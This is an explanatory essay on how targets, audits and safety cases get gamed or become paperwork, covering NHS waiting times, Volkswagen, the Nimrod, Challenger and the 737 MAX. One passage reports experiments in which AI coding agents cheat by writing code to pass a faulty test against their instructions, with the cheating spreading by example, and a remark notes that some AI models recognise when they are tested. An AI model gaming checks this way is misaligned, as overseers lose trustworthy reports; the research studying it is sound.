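- Patients waited longer than four hours, and somebody changed the record.

A government could guess which was most likely if it knew what sort of people ran its hospitals. Bevan and Hood sort them into four types. "Saints" disclose their failures voluntarily, as St George's hospital in London did when it suspended its heart and lung transplants after two runs of bad results. "Honest triers" don't volunteer their failures, but they don't manipulate data either. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" have aims of their own and manipulate data to hide them. Their example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients.

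Neither the transplant deaths nor Shipman's murders would have lowered any star rating, because the ratings didn't cover those kinds of death. The ratings were also unrelated to the quality of adult critical care, so a three-star trust could contain a dreadful clinical service.

One way to tell the four situations apart is to ask patients. In 2004–05, official figures put 96% of A&E visits within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported a visit that short. Patients may misremember how long they waited, especially if they were in pain, so the gap isn't an exact measure of cheating. But the survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, which suggests that performance did improve and that the official figures overstated how good it had become.

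Spot checks on waiting lists at 41 hospital trusts found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three, so most of the bad data may have come from carelessness. But these checks were occasional, and nobody systematically audited the figures behind the ratings. Bevan and Hood call this an "audit hole" and suggest, among other remedies, closing it with systematic audits and making inspections less predictable. They also suspect that ministers preferred not to look for misreporting because they counted the reported successes as their own.

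Exposure didn't necessarily stop ambulance services from altering times. Inspectors named Wiltshire's service as one of the worst offenders. According to Bevan and Hamblin, auditors later found that its control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006. By then the service had changed its leadership at least twice, so the habit is very unlikely to have depended on one dishonest manager.

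### Were the gains real?

Several economists have compared England with the other UK countries. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) measured how waits for planned treatment changed in England and subtracted the change in Scotland over the same years. Relative to Scotland, the average wait fell by 13 days, and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, so they did not shorten waits by treating fewer people.

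The study found few of the harms that critics had predicted. Emergency admissions and lengths of stay did not change relative to Scotland. The proportion of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points among emergency heart attack patients.

Propper and colleagues found that hospitals under more pressure took more patients off the waiting list without treating them. Hospitals could remove patients altogether or suspend them as not ready for treatment, and either step stopped their wait from counting towards the target. For each extra percentage point of patients who were about to breach the target, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, removed 14 more and suspended 8 more. Some removals were proper, since patients die or get treatment elsewhere, and the researchers conclude that the increase was probably either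 better management or too small to affect outcomes. But their quality measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, so they would miss the people this kind of gaming would harm, who came off the list and never had the operation.

Other comparisons gave similar results, with some qualifications. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the comparison was sensitive to which data were used. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales and estimated that the nine-month target cut the number of people waiting between nine and twelve months by 67%. It also found some early shuffling of patients to meet specific targets, which raised the average wait.

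Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined the A&E target at all 155 hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. They found dramatic improvements and no evidence of the predicted harmful side effects. The inspectors saw particular departments keep patients outside in ambulances, which proves that gaming happened but is a poor guide to how common it was. Both findings can be true, because data from 155 trusts can show that such practices didn't dominate but may miss a disaster in one clinic.

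In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied 24.7 million A&E visits between 2011 and 2013 and found a spike in patients leaving just before the four-hour mark, much like the one in the ambulance records. They first tested for invented times, which tend to favour certain final digits. The test suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of the records, so the departments really were hurrying patients through.

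There were no usable records from before the target, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve to waits well away from four hours to estimate how waits would have been distributed without it. Among the patients whom the target affected, the average wait was 21 minutes shorter. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people, some of whom received so little treatment on the wards that they appear to have been admitted only to end their recorded wait. This output distortion cost money, but deaths within 30 days were 14% lower among the affected patients.

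Gruber and colleagues think that shorter waits, not the extra admissions, saved these lives. The number of extra patients a hospital admitted depended on how full its wards were, but the number of lives saved varied little with ward fullness. The target's effect on waits depended on how severe patients' conditions were, and its effect on deaths also varied strongly with severity. The result relies on the assumption that patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have waited longer. The two groups looked similar on characteristics such as age, but could have differed in ways the records don't show.

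The targets seem to have produced real improvements in waiting times, along with a smaller amount of falsification and some serious local harm. It may be difficult to get the improvements without risking the falsification and harm. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which some hospitals had their results published, others received them privately and a third group received nothing. The hospitals with published results made significantly greater efforts to improve. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a measure that gives organisations a reason to improve will probably also give them a reason to game it, so designers should plan for gaming from the start.

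### Volkswagen and Texas City

The A&E departments that brought in extra staff for the measurement period performed well only while they were being measured. Volkswagen used software to get the same effect in emissions tests. American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that recognised this test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn but nobody steers. If the readings matched the test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road the software cut them back, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

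In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University who were not looking for fraud fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted cheating only after California's regulator kept measuring high emissions and the authorities refused to approve its new models.

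Unlike the ambulance staff, nobody at Volkswagen needed to alter a record. The laboratory results were accurate, and any number of repeat tests would have given the same pass. The fraud came to light because somebody measured the cars under conditions that the software did not treat as a test. (Some AI models can also recognise when someone is testing them.)

BP's refinery in Texas City shows how a target can mislead without any cheating. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. An independent panel chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had taken falling injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that process safety was acceptable. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains,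 so they were a poor measure of process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment.

Handrails and gloves can lower an injury rate but do nothing about a faulty level gauge on a tower. Explosions are so rare that a refinery can report few injuries for many years while its equipment deteriorates. If BP's managers neglected the equipment because they were focused on injuries, this was output distortion. But the injury rate was probably never good evidence about the risk of an explosion, which makes it more like the café's stuck thermometer. A stricter audit of BP's injury reports would not have revealed the danger.

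### How gaming spreads

Bevan and Hood expect gaming to spread by a version of Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good. Suppose two ambulance services each reach 70% of urgent calls within the eight-minute target. One starts recording eight minutes and twenty seconds as eight minutes, and reports 76%. The other reports 70%, receives penalty points and has to explain why it is doing worse than its neighbour. Its managers may care just as much about patients, but they have seen that accurate reporting put them at a disadvantage, and next year they may start rounding down too.

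The evidence that gaming spread between organisations in the health service is weak. Bevan and Hood say that the share of organisations that gamed seems to have grown, but their estimates, from 7% to 33%, come from separate studies of different targets. To show that gaming spread, researchers would have had to measure the same kind of gaming repeatedly and know who had seen whose results.

Researchers can run such an experiment with AI agents because they can control exactly what each one sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests had a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could be honest, by submitting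 correct code that failed or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test.

In some experiments the agents could read a record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic label marked each program as accepted or rejected. The results below come from several experiments with the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
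|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Six honest teammates whose code had failed | 14% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat accepted at first, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

The 14% is the closest match to Gresham's law, because those agents saw no cheating, only honest work failing. In a comparison group with an empty record, none cheated. But examples of successful cheating had a far stronger effect. Agents may copy a cheat because the "accepted" label looks like permission, or because the code shows them how to do it. Vaid's results support both explanations, since the same cheat spread much more when it was labelled accepted in the record, but many agents copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it.

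The rules for accepting code could even start the cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated.

Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It did carry over in a smaller experiment, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation,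 compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

Behaviour also differed between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for other models or settings. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, and that genuine solutions from teammates tended to make cheating less common.

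These agents are an imperfect stand-in for hospital managers because they had no jobs to lose and did not compete for star ratings. The experiments therefore mostly test whether gaming spreads by example, and provide less evidence on whether competition forces honest people into it. The task was also unusually harsh, since honest work could never pass. English ambulance services could improve by buying vehicles and changing shifts, and many did. Gaming may spread more slowly where people can succeed honestly.

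Speaking up helped most before the cheat had been accepted. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

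## How do safety cases and compliance records become paperwork?

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a pipe that carried very hot air through the bottom of the fuselage, in a compartment the crew could not get to. About 18 months earlier, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a long study to find such dangers. It listed a fire at this pipe as a hazard, and officials rated the risk as tolerable.

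### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The people who run a plant must explain why it is safe, whereas an inspector with a rulebook checks whether it has the required valves. British nuclear sites have had to produce safety cases since 1965, and offshore oil companies since soon after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, called safety cases the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. An operator that writes one only to satisfy a regulator may learn nothing from it.

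Britain's Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case and a ministry project team carried out the third, according to *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

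BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", many with only a vague note that they needed further work, and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, numbered H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. *The Nimrod Review* recounts that the ministry's team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully, and that QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

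Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed. Anyone who wanted to see all of it had to use one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

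The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected several of its errors, which the Military Aviation Authority lists:

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
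| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover every part |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was a leak about once a fortnight |

If the figure in the last row was meant for a whole aircraft, a fleet of nearly 3,000 Nimrods would have to fly day and night to produce a leak every fortnight. The error in the first row was harmful because anyone who believed that the compartment had fire suppression had less reason to think hard about a fire there.

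*The Nimrod Review* blames a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the manufacturer had added hot-air pipework in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, and the RAF flew the aircraft harder from the late 1990s. Successful flights in the early years were therefore weak evidence that the Nimrod was safe in 2005.

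Investigators who know the outcome can easily see warnings that nobody could have recognised at the time. This hindsight bias is less of a concern with H73, because the entry dates from before the fire and the people who wrote it had marked it as unfinished.

### Out of date or never used

Haddon-Cave listed twelve common faults in military safety cases, some of which are forms of rigid degradation. People writing safety cases for old aircraft searched through decades-old design papers and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring wear and age. Once complete, the safety case stayed on a shelf. Such a document can be accurate when new and badly wrong ten years later, and the remedy is to inspect the aircraft again.

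Other faults on the list concern documents that no decision depends on. Organisations commissioned safety cases because the rules required them, and the format was so mechanical that secretaries at consultancy firms prepared some of them. The writers set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, as the customer wanted. Length helped to justify the invoice and gave the report what Haddon-Cave calls a "thud factor". Auditors checked the process used to produce the document, but rarely whether its content was right. A safety case could have all these faults and still be up to date, so revising it more often would do little to fix them.

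The Nimrod's safety case had both kinds of fault. The entry on insulation ignored the condition of an ageing aircraft, and the sign-off would presumably have gone ahead whatever the reports contained. BAE Systems also gamed the process to some extent by making its work look more complete than it was. The fire suppression entry fits none of these categories because it was wrong from the start, like the café thermometer stuck at four degrees.

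The Nimrod's safety case was never any good, so if anything degraded, it was the practice of writing safety cases. Haddon-Cave's view that the military system "had lost its way" implies that it had once been better. That may be true, but a list of faults can't show it without some measure of how good the earlier safety cases were.

Evidence suggests that the faults were neither new nor limited to the military. Cullen led another inquiry after a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, and published his findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod's safety case began. Witnesses told him that railway safety cases were becoming bureaucratic and that companies wrote them mainly to comply with regulations. A senior railway inspector said that paying outside consultants to write them was "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors "tended to chase paper trails"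 instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, set three conditions for the "probative blindness" mentioned in the first section:

- Somebody carried out a specific safety activity at a particular time.
- People intended it to provide new information about safety, or believed that it did.
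- The organisation's beliefs about safety did not change as a result.

Only the beliefs of the people who make the decisions count, so the third condition is met if engineers become worried but their managers don't. The definition excludes organisations that skip a check altogether and those that learn of a danger but fail to deal with it.

Rae and Alexander applied these conditions to four accidents with detailed official reports. They listed every safety activity the reports mentioned and discarded those that did not fit, such as activities that had never taken place or had nothing to do with the cause. They sorted the remaining sixteen by how each had failed to change anyone's mind, and found four patterns.

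In some cases, the analysis missed the hazard. In 2006, the maker of the lithium-ion batteries for Boeing's 787 airliner drove a nail through one battery cell to see whether a short circuit would spread to the other cells, and concluded that it would not. The company documented only one such test, which it did not run at the battery's maximum operating temperature or on the final design. Thales, which designed the battery system, relied on the result in its risk analysis, Boeing relied on Thales, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's work. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s overheated and the failure spread from cell to cell. Four organisations had accepted the batteries, but on this point they all relied on the same test, so their four approvals provided little more assurance than one.

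People have sometimes blamed the test for a bad result. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the crew tested the cement seal at the bottom of an oil well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe and watching whether it rose again. A rise would mean the seal was leaking. The pressure rose each time. The crew put this down to a "bladder effect" that nobody had described before, and repeated the test on a different pipe. The pressure there stayed low, so they counted the test as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out that day, and 11 people died.

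In a third pattern, people examined bad news more strictly than good news. In 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Managers required engineers to prove that the damage was dangerous, rather than asking for proof that the shuttle was safe. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth.

A warning can gradually get lost as it passes from one group to another. When the Australian government began to subsidise home insulation in 2009, industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving reflective foil. Officials reduced these discussions to short notes about training. Consultants then ran risk workshops, and the resulting register left out training and workplace safety. Four installers died within a year, two of them from electric shocks when metal staples were used with the foil.

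Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make such failures more likely, and the Nimrod's safety case met most of them. The people involved already believed that the aircraft was safe, and they treated the work as a success if it found nothing alarming. The authors had little contact with the crews, and the design was decades old, so any serious problem would have been expensive to fix. (The other conditions are a focus on compliance, a wish for certainty and a lack of the right skills.)

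The method has limits, most of which Rae and Alexander acknowledge. Nobody can observe what an organisation believed before an accident, so Rae and Alexander inferred it from what people did, assuming that people acted reasonably given their beliefs. This assumption rules out negligence from the start, even though a manager who knew about a danger and ignored it would leave much the same evidence as one who didn't know. They also accepted the accident reports' claims about causes at face value, and they describe their own causal claims as "cautious hypotheses".

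The third condition is also too broad, because a sound test of a safe system often changes nobody's mind either. Suppose a manager is already 99.9% sure that a system is safe, and the system passes the working test from the first section, in which a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5. The manager is now 99.99% sure and does nothing differently. The test's value depends on whether an unsafe system would be likely to fail it, and whether a failure would have changed a decision. The Deepwater Horizon crew got failing results and carried on, so a better test probably wouldn't have helped them. The battery makers might well have responded to a failure, but their test was unlikely to produce one, so a better test would have helped.

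The Australian risk register doesn't quite fit the third condition, because officials' beliefs did change. They ended up less aware of the danger than when they started. Rae and Alexander call this "retrograde probative amnesia".

### Why unused documents survive

A document that nobody uses for safety may still be useful to the organisation that owns it. Long before the Nimrod crash, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These structures bring an organisation legitimacy and resources, and help it survive. But following them strictly could interfere with the work, so organisations keep their formal structures separate from what they actually do, which sociologists call decoupling. Meyer and Rowan found that such organisations rely on "a logic of confidence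 and good faith" instead of inspection and evaluation.

At the café, a written food safety procedure may satisfy the council, the insurer and the customers even if the cook has never opened it. This can happen without anyone lying, because the owner may believe that the cook follows the procedure, while the cook may believe that it is for the council. The theory also explains why such a document can last for decades. As long as outsiders value it, the owner has a reason to keep it, and checking whether the cook follows it can only cause trouble.

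Auditors could expose the gap, but they often examine the paperwork too. In his 1994 paper "The Audit Society", the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, quotes Power's description of the "systems audit", which examines an organisation's own arrangements for monitoring itself "rather than the real time practices of the auditee". Such an auditor would check that the café has a temperature sheet and that the manager signs it every month, but would not check the fridge itself.

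Auditing this way makes sense because no auditor can watch every fridge all day, and a good system of control protects the food between visits. But the audit is only as reliable as the sheet, and the auditor has not tested whether the sheet matches the fridge. Power also suggested that the arrangement suits many people because the public expects an audit to reveal more than it does, which lets auditors charge high fees and regulators appear to be in control.

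Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" when studying why paperwork keeps growing. Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* traces the term to 2018 work by Drew Rae and colleagues, who defined it as the "accumulation of safety procedures, documents, roles and activities" that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer. For example, a building site might have two forms for the same hazard because the client and the contractor each require one. Head office might extend a rule about work at height to someone changing a light bulb, or a procedure might become so detailed that nobody can follow it exactly.

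Safety clutter seems to accumulate mainly because adding an activity is easier than removing one. *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, a summary published by the safety software company myosh, reports that none of the organisations studied required evidence before adding an activity. Even attempts to simplify tended to produce more general rules, which are another form of clutter. Lingard found that construction firms were reluctant to remove safety practices even though they were concerned about bloated systems.

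A manager might hesitate to abolish a form because, if somebody later gets hurt, the decision will look reckless, even if the form would have made no difference. Adding a form after an accident is visible proof that the manager has acted. Each new form also seems to take little time, but if a site adds one five-minute daily form every year and never removes any, after 12 years the forms take up an hour a day.

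It is hard to tell which checks are clutter. A check that prevents one death every 20 years will look useless in most of those years, and the staff who find it tedious may be wrong about its value. A position paper from RMIT, a university in Melbourne, therefore calls clutter only a "potential barrier" to safety. Asking for evidence before adding a check avoids some of this difficulty, because nobody depends on the check yet.

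### How strong is the case against paperwork?

Maltby thinks Power greatly overstated the problem. Power never defined an audit, so he could count almost anything called an audit as evidence that audits were taking over. His theory is also hard to refute, since it treats both the success and the failure of audits as reasons for more of them. Christopher Hood and colleagues studied public management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically, and had even declined. As a counterexample to the idea that audits only provide comfort, Maltby cites a 1997 audit, paid for by Nike, that revealed lethal dangers to workers at a supplier's factory in Vietnam.

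She ends by suggesting that the professionals who complain about audits resent being held to account. Some of them probably do, but that doesn't show that the audits work.

Hood and colleagues called Power's thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they have the outcome one wants to explain. Suppose investigators find that nine of ten crashed aircraft had unread safety cases. They would also need to check aircraft that have never crashed, because if nine in ten of those have unread safety cases too, an unread safety case does not help predict a crash. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) addresses this criticism and two others, that he concentrated too much on Britain and that he had no theory of how the effects of auditing persist. He responds with a newer model of how audit trails take shape and in turn shape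 organisations.

The same objection applies to most of the evidence in this section. Rae and Alexander studied four disasters and no successes. They recommend research on everyday operations, such as how often safety activities significantly change a design. Without such research, nobody can say how much paper safety adds to the risk of an accident. But some conclusions don't need a comparison group. QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read, so its signature was no evidence that the analysis was sound.

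Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He told nuclear engineers in 2017 that safety cases were "invaluable" when properly used, because they give people a structure for thinking about what could go wrong. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short and give front-line crews a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Researchers at the University of York had similarly advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of that the system is safe, and to state where more work was needed.

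The ministry kept safety cases and set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying, but it did not adopt the new name. Rae and Alexander think renaming such a common practice would have caused confusion, though they agree that people writing safety cases should set out to find problems. The claim that safety cases are invaluable has the same weakness as the argument against them, since Haddon-Cave's speech gives his opinion as an experienced judge but does not compare accident rates with and without safety cases.

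### Safety cases for AI

AI developers have started to adopt safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research priority in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines this work from a safety engineering perspective and finds that AI researchers use the name but leave out much of the method. Researchers justify AI safety cases partly by pointing to the record of the nuclear and aviation industries, but that record is no reason to trust a safety case made without those industries' methods.

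The biggest difference between proposed AI safety cases and aircraft engineering is when the safety work happens. Most proposals focus on release, when the developer argues that the finished model is safe because tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Engineers test the engines by firing birds into them, but this is one step among many. With a similar approach to AI, the developer would start the safety case before training and keep it up to date until the model was retired. The safety case might explain how the developer chose the training data to limit what the model learns about biological weapons.

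Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. In one example, researchers cite evidence for the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" without explaining how the evidence supports it. If the evidence were that the model failed a set of hacking tests, the argument would have to show that the tests cover what real attackers would try, that the model performed as well as it could, and that users couldn't make it more capable with extra tools. Each of these could be false even if every test result is accurate.

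Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's term for documents that confirm what everyone already believes. They don't accuse AI researchers of wanting this, and they praise the rigour of the testing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar worry about how safety cases affect people's thinking, and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

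The Nimrod case only partly supports this reply. The safety case was written decades after the aircraft was designed, so it does illustrate the risk of leaving the argument until the end. But the people who wrote it had 30 years of records, including records of fuel leaks, and still got the leak rate wrong. A document that covers the whole life of a system can fail in the same way if its writers already know what they want to conclude, or if the reviewers don't read it.

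One proposal that might help comes from Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the first papers on AI safety cases. They suggest that reviewers consider "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. But the ministry rejected a new name for the same document. A separate argument that a model is dangerous, written by people with no stake in its release, would give reviewers a reason to look for a hazard like H73 and make it harder for them to sign off a safety case without reading it.

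## Why do approval gates loosen, or stay fixed while risks change?

The Nimrod's safety case got through partly because an adviser signed it without reading the reports, whereas reviewers of the American space shuttle read a great deal. Before each launch, engineers and managers from NASA and its contractors reviewed the vehicle's condition in a series of formal meetings, and a known fault could delay the launch until someone fixed it or formally accepted the risk. Challenger passed these reviews before its launch on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board, because of a fault that engineers had been discussing since 1981.

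### How burnt seals became normal

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the burning gas inside, with the second ring as a backup for the first. The designers assumed that hot gas would never reach either ring. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned about a fifth of the way through one of the rings.

By the original standard this damage was a failure, although the joint had held. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, traced it to holes in the putty that protected the rings. They later cut pieces out of rings in the laboratory and found that a ring would still seal with nearly twice as much rubber missing as the damage had removed, which gave them a safety margin. The working rule changed from allowing no gas to touch the rings to allowing gas to burn them up to a limit.

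Then the damage got worse. In 1984 soot got past a first ring. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found much more of it. On a flight that April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the backup behind it. NASA responded with a formal launch constraint, which barred shuttle flights until engineers solved the problem or a manager waived the constraint. The manager in charge waived it for the next six flights.

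The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). When a sign of danger appears, people officially acknowledge it, study it, find a reason to accept it, and record the decision. The shuttle flies and comes back. When the next sign appears, they compare it with what they accepted last time instead of with the original design, so each new departure from the design looks small.

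The safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. Shuttles had flown safely 24 times in a row before Challenger's last flight. If the true risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of such a run would still have been 38%. The run therefore raises the odds that the shuttle was very safe, rather than that dangerous, by a factor of less than three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to the reasoning itself. He wrote that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong" and that safety could not be inferred from it.

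### What did the managers believe?

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly if the seals were colder than 12°C (53°F), the lowest temperature the seals had experienced. The forecast was far below that. NASA's managers attacked the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After the discussion, the managers approved the launch.

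Vaughan found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She had started her research expecting something like the common reading, that they knew the danger and gambled because they were under pressure to keep to a schedule. But the waivers were an official procedure with paperwork, and many of the engineers who objected that night had accepted earlier flights with damaged seals. In her account, people were following the rules of an organisation that had come to accept more damage.

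Vaughan's reading fits the years from 1981 to 1985 well, since people who think they are gambling with lives don't usually record it in minutes. It is harder to apply to the evening before the launch. Thiokol reversed its advice without any new data after NASA, its customer, had complained, and one of Thiokol's engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe. Vaughan answers that NASA required numbers in its reviews, and that the engineers' numbers looked inconsistent because seals had leaked on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one.

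The numbers looked inconsistent because the discussion centred on flights with damage. According to the commission, all four launches with seals at 17°C (63°F) or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer launches. The 17 undamaged flights were all warm, so leaving them out hid the pattern. Power's critics accused him of a similar mistake.

An organisation can fix the problem by replacing or punishing managers if they gambled knowingly. But if Vaughan is right, their replacements will probably make similar decisions, because they will inherit the same files, precedents and limits.

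### Boeing's delegated approvals

At NASA, the approval standard loosened even though the same people remained in charge of applying it. With the 737 MAX airliner, the regulator had handed much of the approval work to Boeing, the company seeking approval.

America's aviation regulator, the FAA, can't examine every part of every new aircraft, so under its Organization Designation Authorization programme it lets a unit inside a company certify work on its behalf. The members of Boeing's unit represent the FAA, but Boeing employs them. The arrangement is attractive because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the regulator does.

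The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published its inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX. The committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, activated wrongly. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the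 test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the regulator. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on other safety questions.

Part of the failure was that the approval stayed fixed while the aircraft changed. Boeing first described a mild version of MCAS, then in 2016 let the software move the tail about four times as far in one activation. Key FAA staff didn't learn of the change.

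Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency a say over which of their employees may act on its behalf, and bans managers from interfering with those employees. It also barred the FAA from approving new airliner designs after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults.

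By then, Boeing had not finished two further versions of the MAX, neither of which had such a system. When the law's first firm deadline was about to stop them, Congress lifted it for both versions in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the FAA approved the larger version in October 2026 after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. It is arguable whether the exemption made flying more dangerous, since pilots who fly several versions of one aircraft may be safer if the cockpits match.

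### Delegation withdrawn and returned

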